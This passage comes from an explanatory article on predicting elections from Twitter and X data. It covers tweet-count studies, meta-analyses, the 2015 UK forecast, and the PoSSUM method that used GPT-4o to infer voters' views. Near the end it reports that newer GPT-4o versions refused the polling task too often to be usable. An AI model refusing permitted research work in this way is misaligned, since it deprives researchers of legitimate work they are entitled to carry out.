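He was right about the equation. The newspaper changed the claim to 404 out of 435, and Rojas posted a correction. O'Connor (2013) explained in *Some analysis of tweet shares and "predicting" election outcomes* that the full equation had matched the winner in 92.5% of the 406 races, or about 375, and that the researchers had extrapolated that rate to all 435. Adding the 29 uncontested districts to those 375 also gives 404. O'Connor, whose own group had compared tweets with polls in 2010, thought the paper was reasonable but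 limited.

Tweets alone did much worse. The political scientist Seth Masket reported in *How Not to Publicize Your Research* (Washington Monthly, 2013) that tweet share picked the winner in 72% of the races and got 111 wrong. That is well above chance and better than the three out of six in the Senate test, but incumbents won 84.5% of the races they entered that year. Rothenberg added that House re-election rates had topped 90% in 19 of the previous 23 elections, and that he had rated only slightly more than 100 of the 2010 races as anything other than safe.

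Rojas had a better argument for his method than the 404 figure. HuffPost quotes him as saying that polls concentrate on big races and established candidates, while anyone can collect tweets about any race at any time. The published paper also suggests using social media to supplement the few polls of House races. But the races without polls are often safe seats with obscure challengers, and people don't tweet much about those either. If a sample contains only 20 mentions of the two candidates, the margin of error on their tweet share is about 22 points.

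In Commonwealth Magazine's *Twitter doesn’t have pollsters running scared* (2013), a polling firm replied that the industry would have welcomed the paper if not for the newspaper article. The firm also doubted that a model from 2010 would still work in 2016 or 2020, as people joined and left platforms and changed how they used them.

### Why a significant coefficient isn't a forecast

The tweet coefficient of 0.022 was statistically significant, meaning a coefficient this far from zero would be unlikely if tweets added nothing to the other variables. With 406 races, a very small effect can pass that test. A forecaster also needs to know how much including tweets improves the predictions.

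O'Connor said the most convincing check would have been to run the model with and without tweet share and compare the accuracy. DiGrazia and colleagues didn't report this, but it is possible to estimate part of the answer. Dropping one variable from a regression lowers R² by

t² × (1 − R²) / d

where t is the variable's coefficient divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and d is the number of races minus the number of values the regression had to estimate. The published table gives t = 0.022 / 0.01 = 2.2 and d = 406 − 10 = 396. R² would therefore fall by about 0.001, from 0.92 to 0.919.

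Rounding makes that estimate uncertain, because a standard error printed as 0.01 could be as low as 0.005. The draft's table, which a university course reprints in *Math 154 Computational Statistics* (2021), measured the result in votes and gave more digits. In that table, t was 3.6 and the loss would be about 0.004. In either version, incumbency, past votes and the other variables account for nearly all of the model's explanatory power, and removing tweets would increase the typical error by about a tenth of a point.

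Tweets could also have changed very few of the predicted winners. Going from an even split of mentions to a completely one-sided one moves the Republican's predicted share by 1.1 points. Tweets could therefore change the predicted winner only where the other variables put the Republican between 48.9% and 51.1%. If the predictions followed a bell curve, that would be roughly 20 of the 406 districts, and in most of those the mentions would still have to be very one-sided.

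Livne's team did make this comparison for its model of the 2010 midterms. According to Gayo-Avello, most of the improvement came from information about who followed whom, and the text of the candidates' tweets added only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy.

O'Connor also objected that the researchers tested the equation on the same races they had used to fit it. He suggested calling the results "fitted values" instead of predictions. He was right about the wording, but the researchers estimated only ten values from 406 races, so the equation can't have fit chance features of the data very closely.

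A more serious problem is the national swing. The Republicans gained 63 House seats in 2010, and the regression was fitted to results that already included that swing. Someone using the same variables in October 2010 would have had to guess its size. If the next election had been 5 points worse for the Republicans everywhere, the equation would have overestimated their results by about 5 points in almost every district. Tweets would be valuable if they revealed such a swing in advance, but the study couldn't test this because it compared districts within one election.

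The researchers could have applied the 2010 line to the 2012 tweets and reported the errors. Because the slopes were similar, the typical error would probably have been about the same as in 2010, at 14 or 15 points.

### Tweet counts against past votes

Few countries hold hundreds of comparable two-party races at once, so the wider evidence comes from reviews that pool separate studies. Gayo-Avello's meta-analysis, which he posted as a preprint in June 2012 and published in 2013, was the first to cover the whole literature. The published version includes 16 attempts to predict elections from Twitter, about half of them successful. In every case, the researchers made the prediction after the vote.

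An MAE of 3 points may be good in one election and poor in another, so he compared each result with the past-vote baseline. These are his figures for tweet counts outside the United States.

| Election | Past-vote baseline, MAE (points) | Tweet count, MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, federal, 2009 | 3.75 | 1.65 |
| Ireland, general, 2011 | 6.26 | 5.58 |
| Singapore, general, 2011 | 3.36 | 5.23 |
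| Netherlands, senate, 2011 | 2.38 | 0.89 (raw) or 1.33 (normalised) |

Tweet counts beat the baseline in three of the four elections outside the United States. They did much worse than the baseline in both American examples, the 2008 presidential race and the six Senate races. Counting the Senate races as one case, tweet counts beat the baseline in three of six cases.

The German success depends on leaving out the Pirate Party. The choice of dates matters much less here, because even the worst period Jungherr's group tried would have beaten the baseline.

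In Ireland, the past-vote baseline was unusually weak because Fianna Fáil, the governing party, lost more than half its support. The tweet count's average error was almost 6 points, only 0.7 points lower than the baseline's. Beating the baseline in such a year is much weaker evidence of accuracy than matching a poll.

The Dutch result looks best, but Gayo-Avello had to calculate it himself from the predicted number of seats. The normalised count was off by an average of one seat per party in the 75-seat senate. He notes that the Dutch researchers themselves concluded that counting tweets was a bad way to predict the result.

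The clearest failure outside the United States was in Singapore, in one of the more careful studies. Marko Skoric's team followed 13,000 politically engaged Singaporeans, so they knew where the tweets came from, which most researchers didn't. Singapore bans polls before elections, so a working Twitter forecast would be especially useful there. The team concluded that tweets gave a reasonable indication of the national result but failed at the local level, and that competitiveness and media freedom might affect how well tweets predict results.

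Gayo-Avello thought the successes could be due to chance, or to researchers unintentionally choosing settings that fitted the known result. He pointed out that everyone who had repeated the German method had also ignored minor parties. The preprint concluded that tweet counting "should be avoided in the future". The published article was milder and recommended trying the method on as many elections as possible, to see whether it could beat the baselines consistently.

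Chance is a weak explanation for the European results. A method with no information would beat the past-vote baseline less than half the time, because past votes are a good guide to the size of parties. A stronger objection is that researchers chose the parties, dates and search terms separately for each election, and nobody had shown that one set of rules worked in all of them.

Sentiment analysis did better in the same comparison, beating the baseline in five of the six elections where researchers had tried it. But the Irish and Dutch versions had used polling data, and the success in the Senate races may reflect only the formula's tendency to predict close results. Gayo-Avello called the remaining two successes, in the French elections of 2012, promising.

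The past-vote baseline is fairly simple. Farrell pointed out in 2012 that political scientists already had forecasting models that would be harder to beat, and the published review recommended those models as the standard. The House study's control variables form a similar model, and tweets added almost nothing to it.

### The bias towards positive results

A pooled success rate is meaningful only if the published studies resemble all the studies conducted. Gayo-Avello doubted that they do, because studies with negative results often go unpublished (the file-drawer effect).

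Suppose that 100 teams each apply tweet counts to a different election, and that 20 of them get close to the result. If 80% of the successful teams publish but only 20% of the others do, readers will see 16 successes and 16 failures. The method will appear to work half the time, although it worked one time in five. In general,

published success rate = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) × q)

where s is the true success rate, p is the chance that a success gets published and q is the chance that a failure does. Only when p and q are equal does the published rate match the true one. Nobody knows their values for Twitter studies, so nobody can correct the published rate.

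Gayo-Avello argued that the bias also puts the burden of proof on critics, because once successes seem normal, anyone with a negative result has to explain what went wrong. He found that researchers who reported a success didn't usually repeat or improve their method in a later election. When other people tried the same methods, they usually got worse results, as one would expect if the first results to appear were lucky.

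Critics' choices can also distort the record. After the German study became famous, a failed replication was interesting enough to publish, so q may have risen for tweet counts in particular. Gayo-Avello wrote or co-wrote both studies behind the American failures in his table. He used real data and reported those failures openly, but Singapore is the only failure in the table from a separate team.

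A study that covers every race of one kind largely avoids this problem. DiGrazia and colleagues included all contested House districts, so their data include the 111 races in which tweets alone pointed to the wrong winner. Results from a small selection of races are harder to interpret. *Can Social Media Engagement Predict Election Results?* used 830,796 tweets about nine Senate races from 2014, 2016 and 2018, and concluded that surges in the volume and sentiment of tweets could predict the outcomes. About a hundred Senate seats were up for election in those three years, and a different nine might have given a different result.

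### Reviews since 2017

Later reviews drew on far more studies but were no more encouraging about replacing polls. The 2017 review *Using Social Media to Predict the Future*, which also covered health, economics and other fields, found mixed results and little agreement on how to measure success. It described true replication as almost impossible because researchers couldn't share their data. McKelvey, for example, had told Gelman that her group was reluctant to release its tweets because Twitter could withdraw the group's access to the data at any time. The group eventually published only figures for each district.

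*Electoral and Public Opinion Forecasts with Social Media Data* (Skoric, Liu and Jaidka, 2020) pooled 74 published studies of elections and public opinion. Their accuracy varied widely and was on average worse than the established benchmarks of survey research. Skoric had used the method himself in the Singapore study, which he led.

An earlier version, *Social Media and Electoral Predictions*, covered 45 studies of elections and reached the same conclusion about surveys. It also found that machine learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, generally did better than word lists. The most accurate predictions combined the content of posts with structural features, which describe how people and posts are connected.

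Skoric and colleagues had a theoretical reason to look at structure. Polling rests on the assumption that everyone's opinion should count equally, but some people have much more influence than others in public debate. This may be a good argument for using social media to study how opinion forms, but it is less persuasive for predicting elections, because every vote counts equally.

According to Maruyama and Digiampietri's *From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts* (2026), a 2021 systematic review by Brito and colleagues covered research from 2008 to 2019. Brito opposes relying on one platform, as is clear from the title of a 2024 paper, *Stop trying to predict elections only with Twitter*. Maruyama and Digiampietri began a new review because Gayo-Avello had looked only at Twitter, Skoric's group had said little about computational methods, and Brito's group had stopped before the most recent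 work.

### What pooling can correct

Combining many studies reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't remove a bias that the studies share. Suppose a method's error can fall anywhere between 2 and 10 points, depending on the settings, with an average of 6. A team that tries five unrelated settings after the election and reports the best one will report an error of about 3.3 points on average. If 74 teams do this, the pooled estimate will be very precise but almost 3 points too low.

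Retrospective fits and selective publication both make social media look more accurate than it is, while pollsters publish their final numbers before the vote. If the published Twitter results still lag behind polls on average, fair forecasts would probably lag further behind, which makes the reviews' main finding more convincing. Results also vary so widely between studies that the average is little help in predicting how a given method will do in the next election.

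The comparison between methods is less reliable. A fixed word list leaves a researcher relatively little to adjust once the result is known. A machine-learning model that combines text with data on followers and retweets has many more settings, so it is more likely to fit a past election by chance. There are good independent reasons to think such models analyze tweets better than word lists do. But some of their advantage in the pooled studies may come from this flexibility, and that part would disappear in a forecast made before the election.

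## Forecasts published before the vote

In 2011, Metaxas and colleagues knew of no social media method that had consistently predicted elections before the vote. Mark Huberty, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of the first people to attempt such forecasts for a large number of races, in the 2012 elections to the US House of Representatives.

### Trained on 2010, tried in 2012

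Huberty's 2013 workshop paper, *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, describes a model trained on tweets and results from the 2010 election and used to forecast the 2012 election. He searched Twitter daily for the Republican and Democratic candidates, collecting about 260,000 tweets on 313 districts in 2010 and 1.3 million on 369 districts in 2012. He released the code in advance and published new forecasts daily before the 2012 vote. He later corrected a programming error that had spoiled the last few days' forecasts.

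The model learned which pairs of neighbouring words were associated with wins for each party. Huberty replaced every candidate's name with a placeholder for the party, so that "congressman" followed by a Democrat's name counted as the same phrase in every district. Software then combined several standard learning algorithms, giving more weight to those that did well on races left out of training. The most useful phrases were those that revealed which party held the seat.

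| Districts | Number | Model correct (%) | Incumbency baseline correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, held by a Democrat | 200 | 86 | 69 |
| 2010, held by a Republican | 113 | 99 | 98 |
| 2012, held by a Democrat | 159 | 85 | 90 |
| 2012, held by a Republican | 189 | 90 | 91 |
| 2012, newly drawn with no incumbent | 21 | 67 | – |

In 2010 the model correctly predicted about 35 more races than the incumbency baseline, but in 2012, excluding the new districts, it correctly predicted about ten fewer. Bad luck could partly explain a shortfall of ten races out of 348, though the model's earlier advantage had clearly disappeared.

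Almost all of that advantage came from Democratic seats, in a year when Democrats lost nearly a third of the seats they held in Huberty's sample. A model trained on the 2010 results could adjust its forecasts for the kinds of Democrat who were in trouble that year. In 2012 most incumbents were safe again, and the same adjustments made the forecast worse.

Tweets had the best chance to improve the forecast in the 21 new districts, where there was no incumbent to predict would win. The model got 14 of them right. Coin flips would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

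Huberty also tried tweet counts and word-list sentiment on his data. These were retrospective tests, but he fitted the equations to 2010 and then applied them to 2012. The tweet-count equation was

Republican vote share = 21.99 + 0.62 × previous Republican share + 5.39 × Republican share of tweets

where the share of tweets runs from 0 to 1. Going from none of the tweets to all of them therefore adds 5.4 points. The coefficient was statistically significant, as it had been for DiGrazia and colleagues. But the typical error was 9.20 points with tweets and 9.31 without them, an improvement of about a tenth of a point. That is roughly what DiGrazia and colleagues' published figures also imply.

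In races where each candidate got between 45% and 55% of the vote, the tweet-count equation correctly predicted 63% of winners in 2010 and only 53% in 2012. Across all the 2012 races, adding sentiment to an equation based on past votes did not improve its predictions.

Twitter had changed between the 2010 and 2012 elections, so a given share of the tweets no longer meant the same thing. In 2010 the median Democrat in a Democratic-held district had 123 messages and the median Republican opponent had 91. In 2012 the figures were 585 and 164.

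Huberty's later article, *Can we vote with our tweet?* (2015), concluded that "all known forecasting methods based on social media have failed" when used to predict future elections. He attributed this failure to fundamental properties of social media rather than poor algorithms. His 2012 test supports the claim of failure better than it supports his explanation. One model went out of date within two years, but a model trained on several elections might have depended less on the peculiarities of 2010.

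### The British general election of 2015

In *140 Characters to Victory?*, Burnap, Gibson and colleagues (2015) forecast a multi-party election. They collected 13.9 million tweets naming British parties or their leaders between 28 November 2014 and 9 March 2015, and released their paper on 6 May, the day before the vote.

The researchers first dropped tweets containing more than one of their search terms, because the software couldn't tell which party the writer preferred. A program then scored the emotional words in each remaining tweet from −5 to +5. The researchers removed tweets scoring below −1 and added up the other scores for each party and its leaders, so a very enthusiastic tweet counted for more than a mildly positive one. They used each party's share of the total as its predicted share of the vote.

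Some search terms also matched unrelated tweets. Three people read a random sample of 1,000 tweets and found that 78.9% of those with the word "Labour" were about the Labour Party, but only 19.4% of those with "Greens" were about the British Green Party. Most of the other "Greens" tweets were about the Australian Greens. The researchers reduced both parties' totals to allow for this.

The seat forecast added each party's predicted change in vote share since 2010 to its 2010 result in every constituency. In Halesowen and Rowley Regis, this turned a Conservative lead of 41.2% to 36.6% into a Labour lead of 35.9% to 34.4%, but the Conservatives held the seat. The method also gave the Liberal Democrats −3.8% of the vote there, because they had won 14.8% in 2010 and it subtracted 18.6 points everywhere.

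| Party | Forecast share (%) | Actual share (%) | Forecast seats | Actual seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 29.3 | 36.8 | 285 | 330 |
| Labour | 28.3 | 30.4 | 306 | 232 |
| UKIP | 23.8 | 12.6 | 5 | 1 |
| SNP | 9.2 | 4.7 | 9 | 56 |
| Liberal Democrats | 4.4 | 7.9 | 21 | 8 |
| Greens | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1 | 1 |

The forecast was a parliament without a majority, with Labour as the largest party, but the Conservatives won outright. The mean absolute error for these six parties' vote shares was about 5.1 points, slightly better than the 5.4 points from repeating the 2010 shares. That baseline was very weak because the Liberal Democrats had lost two-thirds of their support. The forecast's seat errors add up to 183, compared with 150 from repeating the 2010 seats.

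The final polls were also inaccurate. On average they put the two main parties about level, at around 34% each, but the Conservatives won by more than 6 points. The Twitter forecast had the Conservatives 1 point ahead, so it was no worse than the polls on that margin, and it used data from two months before the vote. But the polls were close to the right figure for UKIP, a party opposed to EU membership, while the Twitter forecast put UKIP's share at nearly twice the actual figure.

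The forecast gave the Scottish National Party (SNP) far too many votes and far too few seats. The SNP stands only in Scotland, which accounted for about 9.5% of the votes in the United Kingdom, so the forecast share of 9.2% would have required nearly every Scottish vote. Yet the seat calculation added only 7.5 points to the party's share in each Scottish constituency, when the party actually gained about 30. Burnap and colleagues could see before the vote that their seat figure for the SNP was too low, but to correct it they would have needed to know where people were tweeting from, and only about 1% of tweets came with a precise location.

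Forecasts published before the vote still involved arbitrary choices. The researchers gave equal weight to tweets about parties and tweets about leaders. The Conservatives had 10.7% of the positive sentiment about parties and 40.4% of that about leaders, while UKIP had 27.7% and 13.9%. Different weightings of the same tweets could have produced a forecast of either a Conservative collapse or a comfortable Conservative lead.

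### Filling the gaps between polls

Nicholas Beauchamp, a political scientist at Northeastern University, used tweets to estimate what polls would have found in the states and on the days that pollsters had missed. State polls are rare in US presidential campaigns and often concentrate on swing states, according to *Want the most telling presidential polling data?* (O'Connell, 2016), an article from Northeastern.

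Beauchamp (2017), in *Predicting and Interpolating State-Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data*, combined 1,200 state polls from the 2012 campaign with more than 100 million political tweets whose state he knew. In simplified form, the model was

estimated poll result = constant + weight₁ × frequency of word 1 + weight₂ × frequency of word 2 + …

The polls determined the weights. If a word has a weight of 2 and its frequency in a state rises from 1 to 1.5 per thousand words, the estimate for that state rises by 1 point. Beauchamp needed only a reliable link between a word's frequency and the polls, so he didn't have to decide whether the word sounded positive or who was likely to use it.

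Words far outnumber the 1,200 polls, so an ordinary regression could match every poll perfectly by fitting noise. Beauchamp used regularisation, which penalises large weights and removes most words from the model. He tested the model on polls he had left out, and its estimates tracked them.

Checking predictions against many polls is a better test than fitting one election result. But the study was retrospective, covered a single campaign, and predicted polls rather than votes. For a state without polls, tweets are worth adding only if they improve on a useful baseline, such as the state's previous result adjusted for the change in national polls.

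The method can't replace polls because its model is fitted to them. The weights also need regular updating, but a forecaster can refit the model whenever new polls come out, whereas Huberty had to wait two years for new election results.

A model trained on polls also copies their errors. In Keeter's comparison of 27 races for senator or governor and the national House vote, polls for the November 2026 midterms had the direction right but understated the Democrats, particularly in Texas and Georgia. Democrats had been more willing than Republicans to answer surveys, so a shortage of Democratic respondents doesn't explain the miss. A model trained on those polls would have learned to associate people's tweets with figures that were too low for the Democrats and extended the error to states without polls.

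A fixed correction wouldn't have solved this, because many leading pollsters had erred in the opposite direction in 2024, when they understated support for Donald Trump.

A supplement can still be valuable. In *Want the most telling presidential polling data?*, Beauchamp hoped to extend his method to local candidates, city services and countries with few polls. But the places that most need such estimates also have the fewest polls to train the method on.

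### How PoSSUM polls people without asking them

Roberto Cerina of the University of Amsterdam and Raymond Duch of the University of Oxford wanted to use social media more directly, by treating users as members of a survey panel. *Converting the Twitter API into an Online Panel* (Cerina and Duch, 2020), dated 3 November 2020, the day of the US presidential election, describes their first attempt. They paid online workers to judge the age, education, past vote and current preference of 5,350 Twitter users, combined these judgements with the workers' own answers, and weighted the results to match registered voters.

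The estimates still leaned too far towards Joe Biden, so the researchers moved them 4 points towards Trump to match the average forecast from FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined polls. They predicted 339 electoral votes for Biden and 199 for Trump, and Biden won 306 to 232. The forecast was right about the winner, but the correction it took from polls was larger than the final margin in most swing states.

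For the 2024 election, a language model replaced the human readers. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) describes the procedure, whose name stands for Protocol for Surveying Social-media Users with Multimodal LLMs, meaning models that can process images as well as text. The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023, so that data couldn't have included the result.

1. Software searches X for posts from the previous seven days. Half of the search allowance goes to posts naming any of the presidential candidates and half to trending topics, which bring in people who seldom discuss politics.
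2. GPT-4o rejects accounts that don't belong to a real person in the United States. It estimates each remaining person's sex, age, ethnicity, income and 2020 vote, and the software keeps that person only if the sample still needs someone of that kind.
3. The software downloads the person's latest posts, 20 for those found through politics and 40 for those found through trending topics.
4. GPT-4o reads the profile, picture and posts, and chooses the likeliest answer to each survey question. It has to write an explanation before each answer.
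5. A statistical model estimates the preferences of every type of voter and weights them to match the population, using the same general method as the Xbox poll.

The first search covers all the candidates at once because separate searches with equal limits would collect as many posts about a minor candidate as about Trump, exaggerating the minor candidate's support.

Small changes in the instructions can alter a language model's answer, so Cerina asked for each person's vote in four ways and took the most common answer. One version gave only the candidates' names, another listed those on the ballot in the person's state, and a third added the state's 2020 result. The fourth asked for the vote together with age, income and other traits. Many people's posts contained little evidence of their politics, and the final estimates included answers that GPT-4o had marked as highly speculative.

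The quotas, the statistical model, the weights and one of the four sets of instructions all used the 2020 vote. Using past results is sensible in a forecast, but it makes a comparison with the past-vote baseline essential.

### The 2024 forecasts

Cerina and Duch (2024), in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, published their first two forecasts online on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the vote. Their estimate after the Democratic convention in August was 47% for Trump and 46% for Kamala Harris. Trump won the national vote by 1.5 points. The article appeared in a journal's special issue on forecasting the election. According to *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*, five of the models that forecast the Electoral College predicted a Trump win and three predicted a Harris win.

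Cerina ran five PoSSUM polls between August and October and published them on X and GitHub. The last, from 17 to 26 October, used just over 1,000 people. It gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and had the right candidate ahead in Washington, D.C., and every state except Nevada.

For comparison, repeating the 2020 winners would have given 45 correct calls, because only six states changed hands in 2024. A slightly better baseline adds the change in the national margin since 2020 to Trump's 2020 margin in every state. PoSSUM's last poll put that change at 2.5 points towards Trump, which also gives 50 correct calls, with Michigan as the only miss.

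Cerina measured the errors in the margins by the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. It gives large errors more weight than the MAE does. The two baselines here come from the official state results.

| Forecast | Correct calls out of 51 | RMSE on the margin, all states (points) | RMSE, seven swing states (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoSSUM's last poll | 50 | 7.3 | about 3 |
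| Repeating the 2020 margins | 45 | about 5 | about 4 |
| 2020 margins plus 2.5 points for Trump | 50 | about 3 | about 2 |

PoSSUM's state estimates were therefore less accurate overall than repeating the last election's results. They were more accurate in the swing states, but shifting every state equally would have worked better still. The national shift in the last row came from PoSSUM, so the poll detected a real movement, but its estimates of how the states differed made the forecast worse.

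Cerina attributes most of the error to the statistical model pulling unusual states towards the average, which makes safe states look closer than they are without changing the predicted winner. The ranges around the estimates were also too narrow. They should have contained the actual margin 90% of the time but did so only 61% of the time.

The national estimate was also too favourable to Harris. Biden had won by 4.5 points, so the estimated shift of 2.5 points towards Trump implied that Harris would win the national vote by about 2. The actual shift was about 6 points. PoSSUM could still forecast a Trump victory because the swing states favoured him more than the country as a whole did.

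Cerina argues that critics may find it hard to attribute the correct prediction to chance because PoSSUM captured so many patterns. The 50 correct calls are weaker evidence than 50 independent successes would be, because most of the states were safe and the six that changed hands all moved towards Trump. A forecast that detected this one national movement would get most of those six right.

### PoSSUM and the pollsters

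Cerina also compared PoSSUM with 137 pollsters, using each one's latest poll in every state it had covered since 25 July. PoSSUM's accuracy was close to the average pollster's. In the states each pollster covered, PoSSUM's RMSE was 3.3 points lower than CNN/SSRS's, 1.1 lower than YouGov's and 0.5 lower than the New York Times/Siena poll's, but 0.6 points higher than Morning Consult's, 1.4 higher than Emerson's and 2.2 higher than AtlasIntel's.

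This is a good result for a small, automated poll. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the pollsters, whose latest surveys in some states could have been months old, while PoSSUM's was from late October. Cerina also sees a bias against PoSSUM, since pollsters may choose to work in states they know well. Pollsters also don't usually need to predict safe states, where PoSSUM did worst.

Most pollsters overestimated Harris, and PoSSUM did well largely because it overestimated her less. One election is not enough to show whether its method was better or its bias happened to help, because in another year a poll that leaned slightly more Republican than its rivals could be the least accurate.

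PoSSUM was particularly poor on smaller candidates. Across all five polls, with 4,982 responses, it overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points in the average state and Cornel West by 3. Kennedy was polling well when GPT-4o's training data ended, and the instructions didn't include his August 2024 endorsement of Trump. Cerina suggests the model may have repeated old polling figures, but searching for the candidates by name could also have brought in too many of their supporters.

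It is also unclear whether PoSSUM can track changes during a campaign, which is one of the main attractions of using social media to forecast elections. Its five polls of about 1,000 people each were too few to tell, and their movements mostly didn't match those of the polling average.

### Checking what the model inferred

PoSSUM depends on a model's guesses about users who never answered a question. Ideally, researchers would check these guesses by surveying a group of users and comparing their answers with the model's. Cerina recommends this for future work but didn't do it for the 2024 polls.

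The closest available check comes from the 2020 election. Cerina and Duch used GPT-3.5, an older model, to label users from their profiles and ten tweets, and compared its labels with those of paid human readers. Neither set of labels was known to be correct, so agreement shows only that the model and the readers relied on similar evidence.

Their table for the 2020 vote covers 3,537 comparisons, and the labels matched in 81% of them. When both the human reader and the model chose one of the two main candidates, they chose the same one 97% of the time. They disagreed much more about who would vote at all. The readers labelled 354 people as non-voters and the model labelled a similar number, 366, but only 71 people were in both groups.

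GPT-3.5 differed more from the human readers on income and education. In a sample of 1,000, using it in their place would have put about 590 more people in the top income bracket, above $100,000, and 183 more in the group with college degrees. The readers may have made mistakes too, but a difference that large would greatly change the weights.

Weighting can't correct a wrong label and sometimes spreads the error. Suppose 45 of 100 Hispanic users support Trump, and the model labels 20 of those supporters as white. Of the 80 users still labeled Hispanic, 25 support Trump, or 31%. The weighting then applies 31% to all Hispanic voters instead of the correct 45%.

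Something like this may have happened in 2024. PoSSUM's estimates showed Hispanic voters moving only 1.1 points towards Trump since 2020, compared with 18.9 points in the average of other polls. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o classified some right-leaning Hispanic people as white because they didn't fit its stereotypes, and he thinks the error contributed to poor estimates in Arizona and Nevada. The problem didn't affect every group. For Black voters, PoSSUM's figure was 8.7 points and the polling average was 8.4.

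Cerina and Duch also used the GPT-3.5 labels to "forecast" the 2020 result after the election. The RMSE on state margins was about 6 points, compared with 5 for FiveThirtyEight and 3 for shifting every state equally based on the actual national result. GPT-3.5's training data included the outcome, and the researchers used FiveThirtyEight's national forecasts to correct for the kinds of people on Twitter, so this test is weak evidence of how the method would work without polls.

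### Critics and later uses

Cerina quotes an anonymous reviewer of a related paper, who objected that polling is meant to learn from people now, and that the model "does not learn, not from people, and not now". PoSSUM partly addresses this objection by reading recent posts by real people. But when someone's posts contain no clue to their vote, GPT-4o has to rely on what it already associates with people of that age, place and income.

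Cerina accepts that the posts may have contributed less than they seem to have. A language model given only each person's basic traits might have done just as well after the same weighting. Rerunning the final poll without the posts would have tested this, much as removing tweets from Huberty's equation showed how little they added.

Cerina and Duch don't seem to have published a PoSSUM forecast of any later election. Their study of 2020 appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* in March 2026, but it added no advance forecast.

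In *How AI could predict your vote before you leave home*, an August 2026 opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, the data scientist Shay Horovitz argues that likes, searches and purchases could measure opinion better than a few hundred interviews. He cites a 2013 study that used Facebook users' likes to identify their party with about 85% accuracy. That result concerns individuals' politics, and Horovitz doesn't report any election forecast made this way.

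### Replication since X restricted its data

Most of the early studies relied on free access to tweets, but since 2023 researchers have generally had to pay. In 2024, Cerina used X's basic service, which charged $100 for 10,000 posts, because he considered the larger packages too expensive. At that price, the 234,697 tweets from the Massachusetts Senate race would cost about $2,400, Burnap and colleagues' 13.9 million would cost $139,000, and Beauchamp's 100 million would cost $1 million.

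PoSSUM was designed for these limits. It downloads more posts only for people needed for the poll, and Cerina and Duch put the cost of X's data at around $200 for a poll of about 1,000 people. This makes a new forecast affordable, but it doesn't let critics repeat the older studies or check a small sample against everything people posted.

The basic service also didn't offer a random sample of posts. Researchers had to search for particular words, so their choice of words partly determined who entered the sample. The search covered only the previous seven days, so anyone who wanted to test different words had to do so during the campaign.

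Cerina published his code, but the language model is a further obstacle. OpenAI has changed GPT-4o without documenting all the changes, and Cerina found during the campaign that newer versions refused the task too often to be usable. A replacement model's training data may also include the 2024 election result. If that model classified more people as Trump voters than the original had, nobody could be sure whether it had interpreted their posts more accurately or been influenced by that result.
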